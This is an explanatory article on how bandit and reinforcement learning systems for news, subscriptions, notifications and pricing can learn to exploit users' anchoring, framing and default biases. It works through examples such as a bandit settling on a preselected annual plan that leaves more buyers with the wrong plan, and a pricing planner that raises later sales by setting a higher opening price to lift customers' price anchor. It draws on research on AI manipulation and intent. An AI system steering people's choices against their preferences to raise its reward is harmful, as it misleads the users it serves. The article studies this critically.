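# Reinforcement learners that learn to exploit the cognitive biases of their users

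## Learning from reward, and three biases in human choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers have tied to a result they want. Companies use such programs, and simpler versions called bandits, to choose the news stories, advertisements, prices and videos that people see online. The reward is usually based on people's responses, such as clicks, purchases or good ratings. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that such responses depend on how a question or option is presented as well as on what a person wants. A program that maximises these responses can therefore increase its reward by choosing presentations that trigger predictable errors of judgement. If it interacts with the same person repeatedly, it can also increase its reward by changing what that person wants,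 and its designers need not intend either effect.

### A news page as a bandit

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several actions, sees only the reward of the action it picked, and does not plan for effects on later rounds. In the standard example from recommendation, *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats each article available for a slot on Yahoo's front page as a possible action. A click on the chosen article counts as a reward of 1, and no click counts as 0. An article's average reward is therefore its click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click, and maximising reward means maximising clicks.

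Their program is a *contextual* bandit because it also receives a description of the visitor and of each article before it picks. It can therefore choose different articles for different readers (their example is a teenage boy, who is more likely to open an article about iPods than one about retirement plans), and it can use clicks on one article to inform its estimate for a similar one.

The program never sees what the reader would have done with the articles it left out, so if it always showed whatever had done best so far, an article with an unlucky start would never be shown again. The simplest remedy is to show the current favourite most of the time and a random article on a small fraction of visits. LinUCB, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, explores more efficiently. It predicts each article's click rate as a weighted sum of the features in the description, adds a bonus that grows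 with the uncertainty of that prediction, and shows the article with the highest total. In a test on more than 33 million recorded events from the Yahoo page, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that didn't use the descriptions, and its advantage grew as data became scarcer.

Bandits remain in use for news recommendation. Zhang, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage Neural Contextual Bandits for Personalised News Recommendation*, combined them with neural networks that represent readers and stories. They argue that other personalised recommenders only exploit known interests and never explore, which produces biased feedback loops and poorer recommendations in the long run. Exploration is also how a learner finds anything that raises clicks, whether or not anyone had thought of it beforehand.

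### Planning over several visits

A bandit gives up some clicks now to get better estimates later, but it does not account for the possibility that showing someone an article today changes how they respond tomorrow. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, a survey of work at the software company Adobe, describe a contextual bandit as treating every visit as a fresh draw from the population, as if no visitor ever returned.

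To represent people who do come back, they model recommendation as a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- a set of **states**, each summarising what the system has observed about the user at the present visit;
- a set of **actions**, the recommendations it could show;
- **transition** probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a **reward**, here 1 if the user accepts the recommendation and 0 otherwise;
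- a **discount factor** γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks the weight of later rewards.

The "Markov" in the name refers to an assumption: the present state contains everything from the past that bears on the future. A *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses an action given what it has observed, and the learner searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

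r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first visit, r₂ at the second, and so on. With γ at 0 only the present visit counts. The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps whose reward the learner takes into account, and a learner with a horizon of one step is *myopic*. A discount factor above 0 sets no sharp cut-off, but at 0.9 most of the weight falls on roughly the next twenty visits.

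The horizon can change which story a learner chooses, as an invented example shows. Suppose an occasional reader of a news site clicks on a celebrity story 10% of the time and remains an occasional reader. The reader clicks on the first part of a serial only 6% of the time, but one time in five, showing it turns the reader into a regular, who then clicks on 30% of what the site shows. A myopic learner shows the celebrity story because it is more likely to get an immediate click. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of two visits, the celebrity story is still slightly better, with 0.190 expected discounted clicks against 0.186. With three visits, the serial is better, at 0.30 against 0.27. Over an unlimited future, the serial is worth about 2.14 discounted clicks, while always showing celebrity stories is worth 1.

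The measure of success changes with the horizon. Theocharous and colleagues contrast the click-through rate, which divides clicks by visits, with "life-time value", which divides clicks by visitors. Their example is a car maker's website. One policy immediately shows every visitor a purchase discount, and people either accept it or leave the site. Another starts with a finance offer and a servicing deal and holds back the discount, so that visitors return several times before they buy. The second policy can have a lower click-through rate and still produce more clicks per person and more sales, because the policy affects the number of visits.

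*Q-learning* is one of the best-known methods for finding a policy of this kind without knowing the transition probabilities. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, its current estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, in which it receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it corrects that number:

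new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × the highest Q available in s′ − old Q(s, a))

The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values.

Suppose the learner on the invented news site already values the state "regular reader" at 2. It shows the serial to an occasional reader, who does not click but becomes a regular reader. The reward is 0, but the target of the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the estimate for the serial moves up towards 1.8. The learner has credited an action for its effect on the reader, even though there was no click and it does not represent why the reader changed. The reader may have learned something, fallen into a habit, or acquired a new taste. The mathematics represents all of these in the same way, as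 a transition from one state to another.

### Why clicks serve as reward

In all these methods the reward comes from outside and the learner takes it as given, so what it learns depends heavily on what the designers choose to count. They would presumably like to count something such as whether the reader was glad to have seen the article. Li and colleagues describe their aim as long-run user satisfaction, but in the same introduction they set their algorithm to maximise clicks.

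There are practical reasons for this substitution. A click arrives within seconds, is free to collect, and is tied to one particular showing of one item. A busy site records millions of clicks, roughly as many as a trial-and-error method needs. Purchases are rarer but more closely tied to revenue. Ratings record people's own judgement, so they are closer to satisfaction, but many users never give one, and a rating is still a response to a particular presentation at a particular moment. Engagement, the usual name for clicks, viewing time, return visits and similar measures, is a reasonable proxy for satisfaction as long as people mostly click on what they want. The experiments below concern cases where people's choices depend on something else.

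### Anchors, frames and defaults

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic account of such errors in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people judge uncertain quantities by rules of thumb that take little effort and usually work, but that lead to "systematic and predictable errors". Systematic errors matter to a learner because random mistakes average out over thousands of visits, while a mistake in the same direction each time shows up as a difference in average reward.

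*Anchoring* is the pull of a judgement towards a number seen beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of their participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also come from a person's own calculation. High-school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same product starting from 1 gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

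A *framing effect* is a change of choice caused by describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

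Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 600 lives therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 600 lives feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show any individual student switching answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

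The *default effect* is the tendency to keep whichever option is preselected. The best-known evidence comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), which studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, leaving them free to opt out. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives the participation rates among new hires as 49% before the change and 86% after. Choi, Laibson and colleagues put the rise at 48 percentage points, which implies a lower starting rate, and add that participation across the whole company rose by 11 points within fifteen months. The company did not assign the rule at random, so the comparison is between people hired at different times. But Madrian and Shea also found that many automatically enrolled employees kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset investment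 fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. A change in who joined the company would not easily explain this. Madrian and Shea attribute it partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Unlike inertia, following what looks like an employer's advice is a response to information, and perhaps a sensible one.

In the related *decoy effect*, adding an option that is plainly worse than a similar existing one makes people more likely to choose the existing one, even though hardly anybody picks the new option. For example, a café can sell more large coffees by pricing the medium almost as high as the large.

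Most of the classic demonstrations are one-off questions on paper, unlike an exchange with an adaptive program. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, looked for anchoring and framing in a task closer to such an exchange. They had 400 people search for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with an AI helper that controlled one dial. Both effects appeared in how people worked with the helper, and some participants, especially those who saw their scores as losses, relied on it too much and ended with worse results. The anchoring result is weaker evidence of error than the wheel of fortune experiment, because the anchor was the best attainable score, which is useful to know when deciding whether to stop searching.

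### What people choose, prefer, and would prefer on reflection

A *choice* is what a person does on one occasion, given one presentation of the options. A *preference* is the person's ranking of the outcomes, which carries over from one presentation to another. A *reflective preference* is the ranking the person would hold if they knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over. The three usually agree, and people don't distinguish them in ordinary speech.

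Another experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper clearly separates what people choose from what they prefer. Students faced two decisions at once. In one they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000; in the other, a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most of them, 73%, chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the opposite pair. Added up, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair is $10 better either way, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When another 86 people were shown these combined options, all of them chose the better one. The first group also preferred more money, but the layout of the question led them to choose against that preference.

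The disease problem is less clear-cut. Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational person's preference should not reverse with the frame, and on that view at least one of the two majorities chose wrongly. But neither programme gives the better result in every outcome, and a student may have had no settled view about gambling with lives before being asked. Seeing both wordings would show such a person that there is an inconsistency to resolve, but not how to resolve it. Much the same is true of an employee who would stay in the pension plan under one rule and stay out under the other, and who may have only a weak view about saving.

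A stable preference can also differ from what the person would endorse. Suppose a reader consistently opens celebrity gossip, wherever it appears on the page and whatever the headline. Anchoring and framing don't explain these clicks, so the reader does prefer gossip. Yet the same reader may sincerely say that the time would be better spent on local politics. A recommender rewarded for clicks gets the same reward for the gossip as for an article the reader would be glad to have read, or one opened only because of its position on the page.

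Choices can be recorded directly, but preferences have to be inferred from many choices under varied presentations, and the inference needs assumptions about which variations should make no difference. Reflective preferences are even harder to infer, because they concern what someone *would* think under conditions that mostly never occur. Anyone who appeals to them has to specify which facts the person knows, how much time they have to reflect, and whether they are reflecting as they were when they first opened the site or as they are after using it for a year.

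## Bias exploitation: a bandit that chooses how options are presented

The news bandit chose among articles, but the same algorithm works just as well when its actions are different ways of presenting a single article or product, such as several headlines, or a checkbox ticked or unticked by default. *Bias exploitation* means choosing an action because it triggers a bias that raises reward, without changing the user's preferences. The learner doesn't have to represent the bias to do this. It picks the action because the estimated reward is high, and the bias makes that reward high.

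### A preselected subscription plan

Suppose a company sells a subscription by the year or by the month. Of its buyers, 40% want the annual plan and 60% want the monthly one. The order page preselects one plan, and 30% of the buyers in each group keep that plan, whichever it is. The others take the plan they want.

When the page preselects the annual plan, 30% of buyers keep that selection and 40% of the remaining 70% choose the annual plan themselves, so 58% of all buyers end up with it. When the page preselects the monthly plan, the first 30% keep that instead, and the annual plan's share falls to 28%.

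| | Annual preselected | Monthly preselected |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who take the annual plan | 58% | 28% |
| Buyers who get the plan they wanted | 82% | 88% |
| Buyers who get the wrong plan | 18% | 12% |

Suppose a bandit now chooses the preselected plan for each new buyer and receives a reward of 1 for every annual sale. A common method, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a probability distribution over each action's true success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. An action with few trials has a wide distribution, so it still gets chosen sometimes, but less often as evidence against it accumulates. After 40 buyers on each page, a typical tally would be 23 annual sales with the annual plan preselected and 11 with the monthly plan preselected. The program would then preselect the monthly plan for fewer than one buyer in a hundred. It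 has in effect settled on the annual default, and 18% of buyers now get the wrong plan instead of 12%.

If the reward were 1 for every buyer who gets the plan they wanted, the same program would settle on the monthly default. It would take longer, because the gap between the pages would be 6 points instead of 30, and reaching the same confidence would take about 570 buyers per page. It would also have to infer which plan each buyer wanted, because the order page records only which one they took.

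The gain from the annual default doesn't depend on what buyers want. If a share *d* of buyers keeps whichever plan is preselected and a share *p* wants the annual plan, preselecting the annual plan raises its share of sales from (1 − *d*)*p* to *d* + (1 − *d*)*p*, a difference of *d*. The share of buyers who end up with the wrong plan is *d*(1 − *p*) under the annual default and *dp* under the monthly one. So if 60% of buyers had wanted the annual plan, the bandit would still have preselected it for the same gain in reward, but fewer buyers would have ended up with the wrong plan than under the monthly default.

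### What the argument assumes

The example is an instance of a general argument with four premises:

- The reward depends only on the response that the system observes.
- The response varies with the presentation while preferences stay fixed, and the variation is on average in the direction that raises reward.
- The presentation is among the learner's actions.
- The learner explores enough to tell the presentations apart.

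If all four premises hold, a bandit will come to favour the presentation with the highest average reward, and if that presentation does best because of a bias, the bandit has learned to exploit the bias. This follows almost trivially, since bandits are designed to find the action with the highest average reward, so the premises need more scrutiny than the inference.

Some systems base their reward only on clicks. Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works*, the documentation for a newsroom tool, describes Thompson sampling in which a unique click on a headline counts as a success and a showing without a click as a failure. Nothing that happens after the click enters the calculation. Netflix, which uses a bandit to choose the picture that represents a film or series to each member, aimed to reward more than the click. Slides that Justin Basilico of Netflix presented at the software conference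 QCon (2018) list watching and enjoying the title as a good outcome, and abandoning it or not enjoying it as bad ones. Under this scheme, a misleading picture that gets people to start a film and give up after five minutes would receive no reward. But enjoyment is about as hard to observe as which plan a buyer wanted.

Adding later signals to the reward can also help less than hoped. Before the 2020 American election, several campaign websites prechecked a box that turned a donation into a weekly one. Campaigns did this at different times, so Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) could compare donations with and without the box. Their paper, *Dark defaults*, reports that the boxes brought in over $43 million and raised refund requests by almost $3 million. Only weekly donations increased, which suggests that many donors had not intended to make them. People set these defaults, but a bandit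 rewarded for donations minus refunds would have set them too, since the refund requests came to only about 7% of the gain.

The effect of presentation on users' responses varies widely from case to case. *Test headlines on News Media by Multi-Armed Bandit* (Sawa, 2020) describes a bandit for headlines on a news homepage, which tripled the click rate in some cases and made almost no difference in others. Even a tripled click rate is by itself poor evidence that the bandit exploited a bias. One headline may get more clicks than another because it exaggerates, or because it tells readers what the article is about, in which case they are responding to information. The bandit learns to favor both kinds of headline in the same way.

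People usually write the options, so they decide whether the bandit's actions include how something is presented. Marshall (2016), in *Washington Post's 'Bandito' Tool Optimizes Content For Clicks*, reported that the newspaper's editors entered versions of an article with different headlines, images and teasers, and the program detected which one readers clicked on. Designers can exclude misleading options. Marketing Magazine's *Artwork personalisation at Netflix*, a repost of the company's own account, says that every picture in the pool should be informative and representative of the title, to avoid "clickbait". If this works, the argument fails for misleading pictures, because the bandit can choose only from the pool.

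However, this works only to the extent that people recognise what to leave out. *Dark patterns* are interface designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, links each type it found to the biases behind it, such as the default effect. People made those designs by hand, but *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (2024), which draws on focus groups about such designs, concludes that designers use biases both deliberately and unintentionally. A pool of headlines or order pages can therefore contain an anchor or an appeal to guilt that nobody planned, and a bandit will favour it if it yields more reward than the rest.

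How well a bandit can explore depends mostly on traffic. Sawa's system ends a test only after more than 100,000 showings and two hours, with confidence above 97.5%. Tests need so many showings because click rates are low. Telling a rate of 5.5% from one of 5%, with the confidence that 40 buyers per page gave in the subscription example, takes about 32,000 showings of each headline, and a news story may be stale by then. Yahoo used to divide readers equally among the candidate headlines for a fixed period and then switch everyone to the winner. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach* (2019) describes a replacement that wastes fewer showings by moving traffic towards the better headlines during the test. A small site would still probably never detect a slight framing effect, but it could detect a default effect of 30 points in an afternoon.

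### Duolingo's reminders

The language-learning app Duolingo has used a bandit on a very large scale to choose the wording of its daily practice reminders. Staff write and test a pool of templates in advance. The bandit replaced random selection from this pool, and it is rewarded when a learner completes a lesson. To build it, engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks. Duolingo has since released these data, which record the template used and whether the user responded within two hours.

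*A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020) describes two ways in which Duolingo's problem differs from the standard bandit problem. Actions, which here are notification templates, "sleep" when they are unavailable. For example, a reminder about a streak wager can't go to a learner who hasn't made one. This distorts comparisons between templates, because some are available only for devoted learners, who would have practised anyway. The engineers therefore scored each template only against others sent to the same type of learner. Actions "recover" because a template becomes less effective with repetition and regains its effect after a rest. An ordinary bandit would find the best template and send it every day, whereas Duolingo's version lowers the score of any template the learner has seen recently, by an amount that fades along the forgetting curve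 the app uses for vocabulary. The engineers wrote this penalty by hand after confirming the novelty effect in the data, so the algorithm handles the effect of repetition without planning ahead.

The paper reports 0.5% more daily users and 2% better retention of new users. These percentages are small, but Duolingo has a very large number of users, and it says the bandit helped tens of thousands of new learners return to their lessons.

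It is unclear whether the bandit succeeded by exploiting a bias. The one successful template that Duolingo's account names, "Time for [language]", appeals to neither guilt nor loss. It worked very well for learners of Chinese but was usually not the best for learners of English. Elsewhere, the company openly describes appealing to both guilt and loss. Duolingo explains that its streak, a count of consecutive days of practice, relies on "loss aversion", which it calls an internal bias, and that reminders urge learners not to lose their progress. In *How to make learning as addictive as social media*, the company's chief executive, von Ahn (2023), said that an AI system chooses the content of each notification to maximise the chance that people come back. He also described a "passive aggressive" message, sent after a week of absence, which tells learners that the reminders don't seem to be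 working and will stop. He said people return because they feel that the app's owl has given up on them.

Von Ahn, however, describes that message as the staff's idea, not something the algorithm discovered. Without the effect of each template, we cannot tell how much of the 0.5% came from guilt or fear of loss, how much from novelty, and how much from wordings that suited people better. An ordinary test of wordings at the same company shows that such effects are hard to predict. Neowin reports that when Duolingo's request to turn on notifications mentioned learning goals, opt-ins rose by 8% among German users, while a similar change made no difference among Spanish speakers. Duolingo's bandit meets the premises about reward, choice of presentation and exploration, and is strong evidence that wording alone can change what people do, but whether it exploited a bias in the sense defined above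 remains open.

### Incentive, covertness and harm

Even a clear case of bias exploitation isn't necessarily manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine the criteria into a definition of their own, because each raises problems.

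A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the system's action through some variable to its reward, the system has an incentive to control that variable. In the subscription example, the preselected plan and the buyer's preference each have an arrow to the buyer's choice, and the choice has an arrow to the reward. No arrow runs from the preselected plan to the preference, so the bandit has an incentive to control what buyers choose but not what they want.

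In user tampering, a recommender changes its user's preferences or opinions as a means to later reward. The central difference is that bias exploitation needs no change in the user. It works even on a visitor the system sees only once, so a myopic learner can do it. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that such one-step incentives are partly behind the spread of clickbait and angry posts on social media, with recommenders learning that sensational language brings immediate engagement. In support, they point out that companies have had to use explicit rules to push such posts down. They also grant that network effects and supply and demand account for at least some of the spread.

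*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. The buyer can see the preselected plan, but not that a program chose it because some people leave the preselected option unchanged. Carroll and colleagues find no general answer to how much of this a person must be unaware of. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. Much bias exploitation would not meet that definition, because most shoppers assume that a company would like to sell them the bigger plan, and Duolingo openly says that it wants people to do their lessons. But the wheel of fortune experiment suggests that knowing about an influence doesn't always weaken it.

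Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of *harm* on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. The effect of the annual default therefore depends on what the page would have shown instead. Compared with the monthly default, it leaves 18% of buyers worse off, those who keep defaults and want the monthly plan, and another 12% better off. Compared with a page that selects nothing and makes everyone choose, it leaves 18% worse off and nobody better off, if people would then pick the plan they want.

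Bias exploitation works by the same mechanism as *nudging*, which changes how options are presented so as to alter behaviour predictably, without removing options or changing financial incentives. A standard example of a nudge is automatic enrolment in a pension plan. If a bandit rewarded for matching buyers with the right plan preselected the monthly one, it would be both nudging them and exploiting their bias. But people who defend nudges usually assume that somebody has judged what is good for the person, while only the reward determines which choices a bandit steers people towards. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, calls the commercial version "nudging for profit".

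*Personalisation* gives different people different things, usually to match what they want. Suppose the subscription bandit were given data showing exactly which plan each buyer wanted. If it were rewarded for right plans, it would preselect each buyer's own plan, and nobody would get the wrong one. If it were rewarded for annual sales, it would still preselect the annual plan for everyone, because doing so raises the chance of an annual sale by 30 percentage points in both groups. Data on who keeps defaults could well change its choices, though, if attentive buyers sometimes left in annoyance at the annual default. The bandit would then personalise by susceptibility, showing that default only to the buyers most likely to overlook it.

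Carroll and colleagues describe *persuasion* as influence that the person knows about and meaningfully assents to. A reminder from an app that the learner installed and allowed to send notifications comes fairly close, even when it plays on guilt. Carroll and colleagues similarly allow that graphic images of the dangers of smoking don't seem clearly manipulative, even though they add no information. A preselected box is further from persuasion because it offers no reason to prefer the annual plan, except to buyers who read it as a recommendation, as some employees apparently did with their pension default.

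### Intent without a model of the user

The subscription bandit keeps two tallies of successes and failures. It has no representation of buyers, their preferences or the default effect, so one may doubt that it can manipulate anyone. The doubt is about whether it has *intent*. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system that "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that there is no consensus on how to test for intent, and the tests they review give different results for the bandit.

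Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose that a system intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and rated none of them higher by its own model of the world and its own objective. The bandit meets this definition if its two tallies count as a model of the world. Hal Ashton, a co-author of the paper, also requires that the system foresee the result. The tallies predict annual sales, so the bandit intends the sale. It does not intend the buyer's mistake, because nothing in it predicts that a buyer will end up with a plan they didn't want.

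A third proposal is a behavioural test of whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. If buyers stopped keeping defaults, the annual page would lose its advantage, and a bandit that was still learning would stop favouring it. A program with the fixed rule "always preselect annual" would keep showing it. So although both programs show buyers the same page, only the bandit shows it because of its effect on them.

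Adaptation also helps distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to call it manipulation when a system does something covert and harmful while still trying actions at random. The bandit's first few dozen annual defaults are accidents of that kind, but the thousandth is part of a learned pattern, even though the page is identical. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which asks what the European law should mean by "purposefully" manipulative techniques, also distinguishes incidental behaviour from a systematic pattern, and holds that intent does not require human-like reasoning.

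If responding systematically to its own effects is enough for a system to have intent, then a learner with no model of the user can manipulate people, provided its influence is covert and harmful. Daniel Susser and colleagues, whose definition Carroll and colleagues quote, require more. They say a manipulator must intentionally influence people by targeting their vulnerabilities. A learner that only keeps a pair of tallies does not target anything so specific. Marcia Baron requires only that a human manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to reach it. That description fits the company better than the program. Employees who see annual sales of 58% on one page and 28% on the other, with the same kind of buyers on both, have good reason to suspect that the page is causing the difference, and they can change the reward. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system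 does not make its designers any less responsible.

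## Exploiting anchors and habits of choice over repeated interactions

In the subscription example, the preselected plan had its whole effect within one visit, so the order page could ignore a buyer's history. But many sellers and apps deal with the same people for months. What someone saw or received last time can then bias their next choice, and a learner that plans ahead can choose what to show or give them now to influence what they choose later. Economists have analyzed this in most detail for prices.

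### Past prices as anchors

Customers who see a product repeatedly form an idea of its normal price, which economists call the *reference price*. It acts as an anchor, because a price below it looks like a bargain and a price above it looks like a rip-off. Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, use a model in which expected demand at price p and reference price r is

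H(p) + η⁺ × (r − p) when p is below r, and

H(p) − η⁻ × (p − r) when p is above r.

Here H(p) is the amount customers would buy if they had no reference price in mind. The constant η⁺ sets how strongly a price below the reference price attracts them, and η⁻ sets how strongly a price above it deters them. Customers are loss-averse if η⁻ is larger than η⁺.

Models also need a rule for how the anchor moves. The usual one is *exponential smoothing*:

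new r = ζ × old r + (1 − ζ) × latest price

With ζ at 0.5, the latest price makes up half of the anchor, the price before it a quarter, and a price from ten periods back less than a thousandth. Agrawal and Tang instead propose *plain averaging*, in which the anchor is the mean of the starting anchor and every price since. They argue that this suits online shopping, where people no longer depend on memory for old prices. Google labels hotel rooms with phrases such as "28% less than usual", Amazon shows a "Was Price", and several websites exist only to track prices.

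The choice of rule matters a lot to a seller who might want to plant an anchor. Under smoothing, a planted anchor fades within a few periods. Earlier work that Agrawal and Tang cite found that, for loss-averse customers and linear demand, the best fixed price earns almost as much as the best sequence of prices, and the total gap stays below a constant however long the selling continues. Under averaging, this gap can grow in proportion to the number of periods.

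A two-period example shows how planting works. Let demand in each period be 10 − p + 0.5(r − p), where p is the price and r is the anchor. The anchor is 5 in the first period and the average of 5 and the first price in the second. Smoothing with ζ = 0.5 would give the same anchor here because there is only one past price to average. A myopic seller maximizes only first-period revenue, p × (12.5 − 1.5p), and so sets a price of 4.17. A planner counts the revenue of both periods and chooses a higher first price.

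| | Myopic seller | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| First price | 4.17 | 4.51 |
| First-period revenue | 26.04 | 25.86 |
| Anchor in the second period | 4.58 | 4.76 |
| Second price | 4.10 | 4.13 |
| Second-period revenue | 25.18 | 25.53 |
| Total revenue (from unrounded figures) | 51.22 | 51.40 |

The planner overcharges in the first period to raise the anchor, and loses 0.18 by doing so. The second price is then 13% below what customers regard as normal, compared with 11% for the myopic seller, so they buy slightly more even though they pay slightly more. This gains the planner 0.35. What customers want hasn't changed, since the part of demand that ignores the anchor, 10 − p, is the same throughout. By the definitions used here, this is bias exploitation and not preference shift, although the seller has to look ahead to do it.

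The planner's advantage is only about 0.3% here, but it grows over a longer run when the anchor is the average of past prices. With the same demand over very many periods, the best fixed price is 5, which earns about 25 per period because the anchor also settles at 5. A seller who charges 5.77 for the first half of the periods and 4.46 for the second half earns about 25.57 per period. Agrawal and Tang use such a two-price policy to prove that fixed prices can earn far less than changing ones.

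They also show that some *markdown* policy, one in which the price never rises, is always optimal or close to it. If a plan charges 4 in one period and 6 in the next, swapping the two prices changes nothing in later periods, because both count equally in every later average. But the 4 now follows the 6 and looks like more of a bargain, whereas in the old order the 6 followed the 4 and looked worse. If bargains attract customers at least as strongly as rip-offs repel them, the swap raises revenue. Repeating it removes every price increase, so the best plan is a markdown.

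Loss-averse customers complicate this, because a high opening price may be well above their initial anchor and deter many of them from buying. But the anchor is an average of only a few prices at first, so it soon catches up with the price. Agrawal and Tang show that the resulting loss of revenue grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods. When H is linear, their near-optimal plan may hold the highest permitted price for a while and then cut it in smaller and smaller steps.

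### Learning the anchor effect from sales

A seller who doesn't know the demand curve has to learn it while selling. In *Learning to Price with Reference Effects*, Kazerouni and Van Roy (2017) treat this as a reinforcement learning problem. Their seller launches one product after another, for example a new coat each autumn, and can change the price every week of the season. Their algorithm extends Thompson sampling from single actions to whole plans. At the start of a season it draws one demand model at random, with higher probability for models that fit past sales. It computes the sequence of prices that would earn the most if that model were true, sets those prices, and updates the probabilities using the results.

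The algorithm has to try out sequences of prices because strong sales at 40 might come from 40 being cheap, or from the price having been 60 the week before. Kazerouni and Van Roy prove that the total revenue lost through not knowing demand in advance grows roughly with the square root of the number of seasons, so the loss per season shrinks towards zero. They describe the seller as learning "how to influence consumer behavior".

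Their seller starts afresh with each product, whereas Agrawal and Tang's has one product and one long price history, which makes mistakes harder to repair. After 1,000 periods of averaging, a seller with the wrong anchor may need about as many more periods to move it. Under linear demand, the same two numbers determine both the near-optimal markdown plan and the myopic price, which maximises revenue in a single period. Their algorithm can therefore experiment with myopic prices, estimate the two numbers from the response, and use them to plan the markdowns. Its total loss also grows roughly with the square root of time. No algorithm can improve on that rate even when customers ignore past prices, so having to learn the anchor effect as well adds little to the loss.

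These results are theorems about model customers, and the models leave out waiting and competition, both of which would weaken the strategy in a real shop. Demand in each period depends only on current and past prices, so nobody holds off for a better deal, but a real customer who recognises a markdown pattern has good reason to wait for the next cut. Kazerouni and Van Roy's seller is also a monopolist, while many real customers can check what a competitor charges. Responding to past prices may not always be an error, either. When a price is unusually high, it can be sensible to come back next week, and the reference price then carries information about the market as well as distorting judgement. The seller's algorithm would learn the same prices whether or not the customer's response is an error.

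### Displayed ratings as anchors

Recommender systems often show people the rating that the system predicts they will give to a film or a song. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) used three laboratory experiments to test whether this predicted rating acts as an anchor. In the first two, participants in different conditions received different recommendations and rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The third looked at how finely the effect varied within individual participants.

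Viewers' ratings moved towards the displayed rating. The effect was linear over the range tested, so doubling the error in the displayed rating doubled the shift. Unlike the effect of the wheel of fortune, it also depended on how reliable people thought the source of the number was. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect was not purely numerical. Some participants may have taken the number as advice, although they had just watched the programme, and a prediction of how much they would like it should have told them little new.

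*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports the same effect on the prices people name, in three experiments with digital songs. Both randomly assigned recommendations and real recommendations with errors added by the experimenters changed how much participants were willing to pay. The effect remained in the third experiment, where everyone had to listen to a sample before naming a price, so uncertainty about what a song sounds like does not fully explain it.

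Recommenders learn from ratings, so an anchored rating becomes part of the data behind the next prediction. To see what follows, let q be the rating a viewer would give without seeing any prediction, and x the rating on display. If the pull is linear with strength k, the viewer gives a rating of

q + k × (x − q)

This example uses k = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple; the value doesn't come from the two experimental papers. A viewer who would have given a programme two stars sees a prediction of four and gives it three. The company compares the prediction with the rating and finds an error of one star, although the true error was two, so its recommender looks twice as accurate as it is. The three-star rating then enters the training data, and the next prediction for this viewer, or for others like them, will also be too high.

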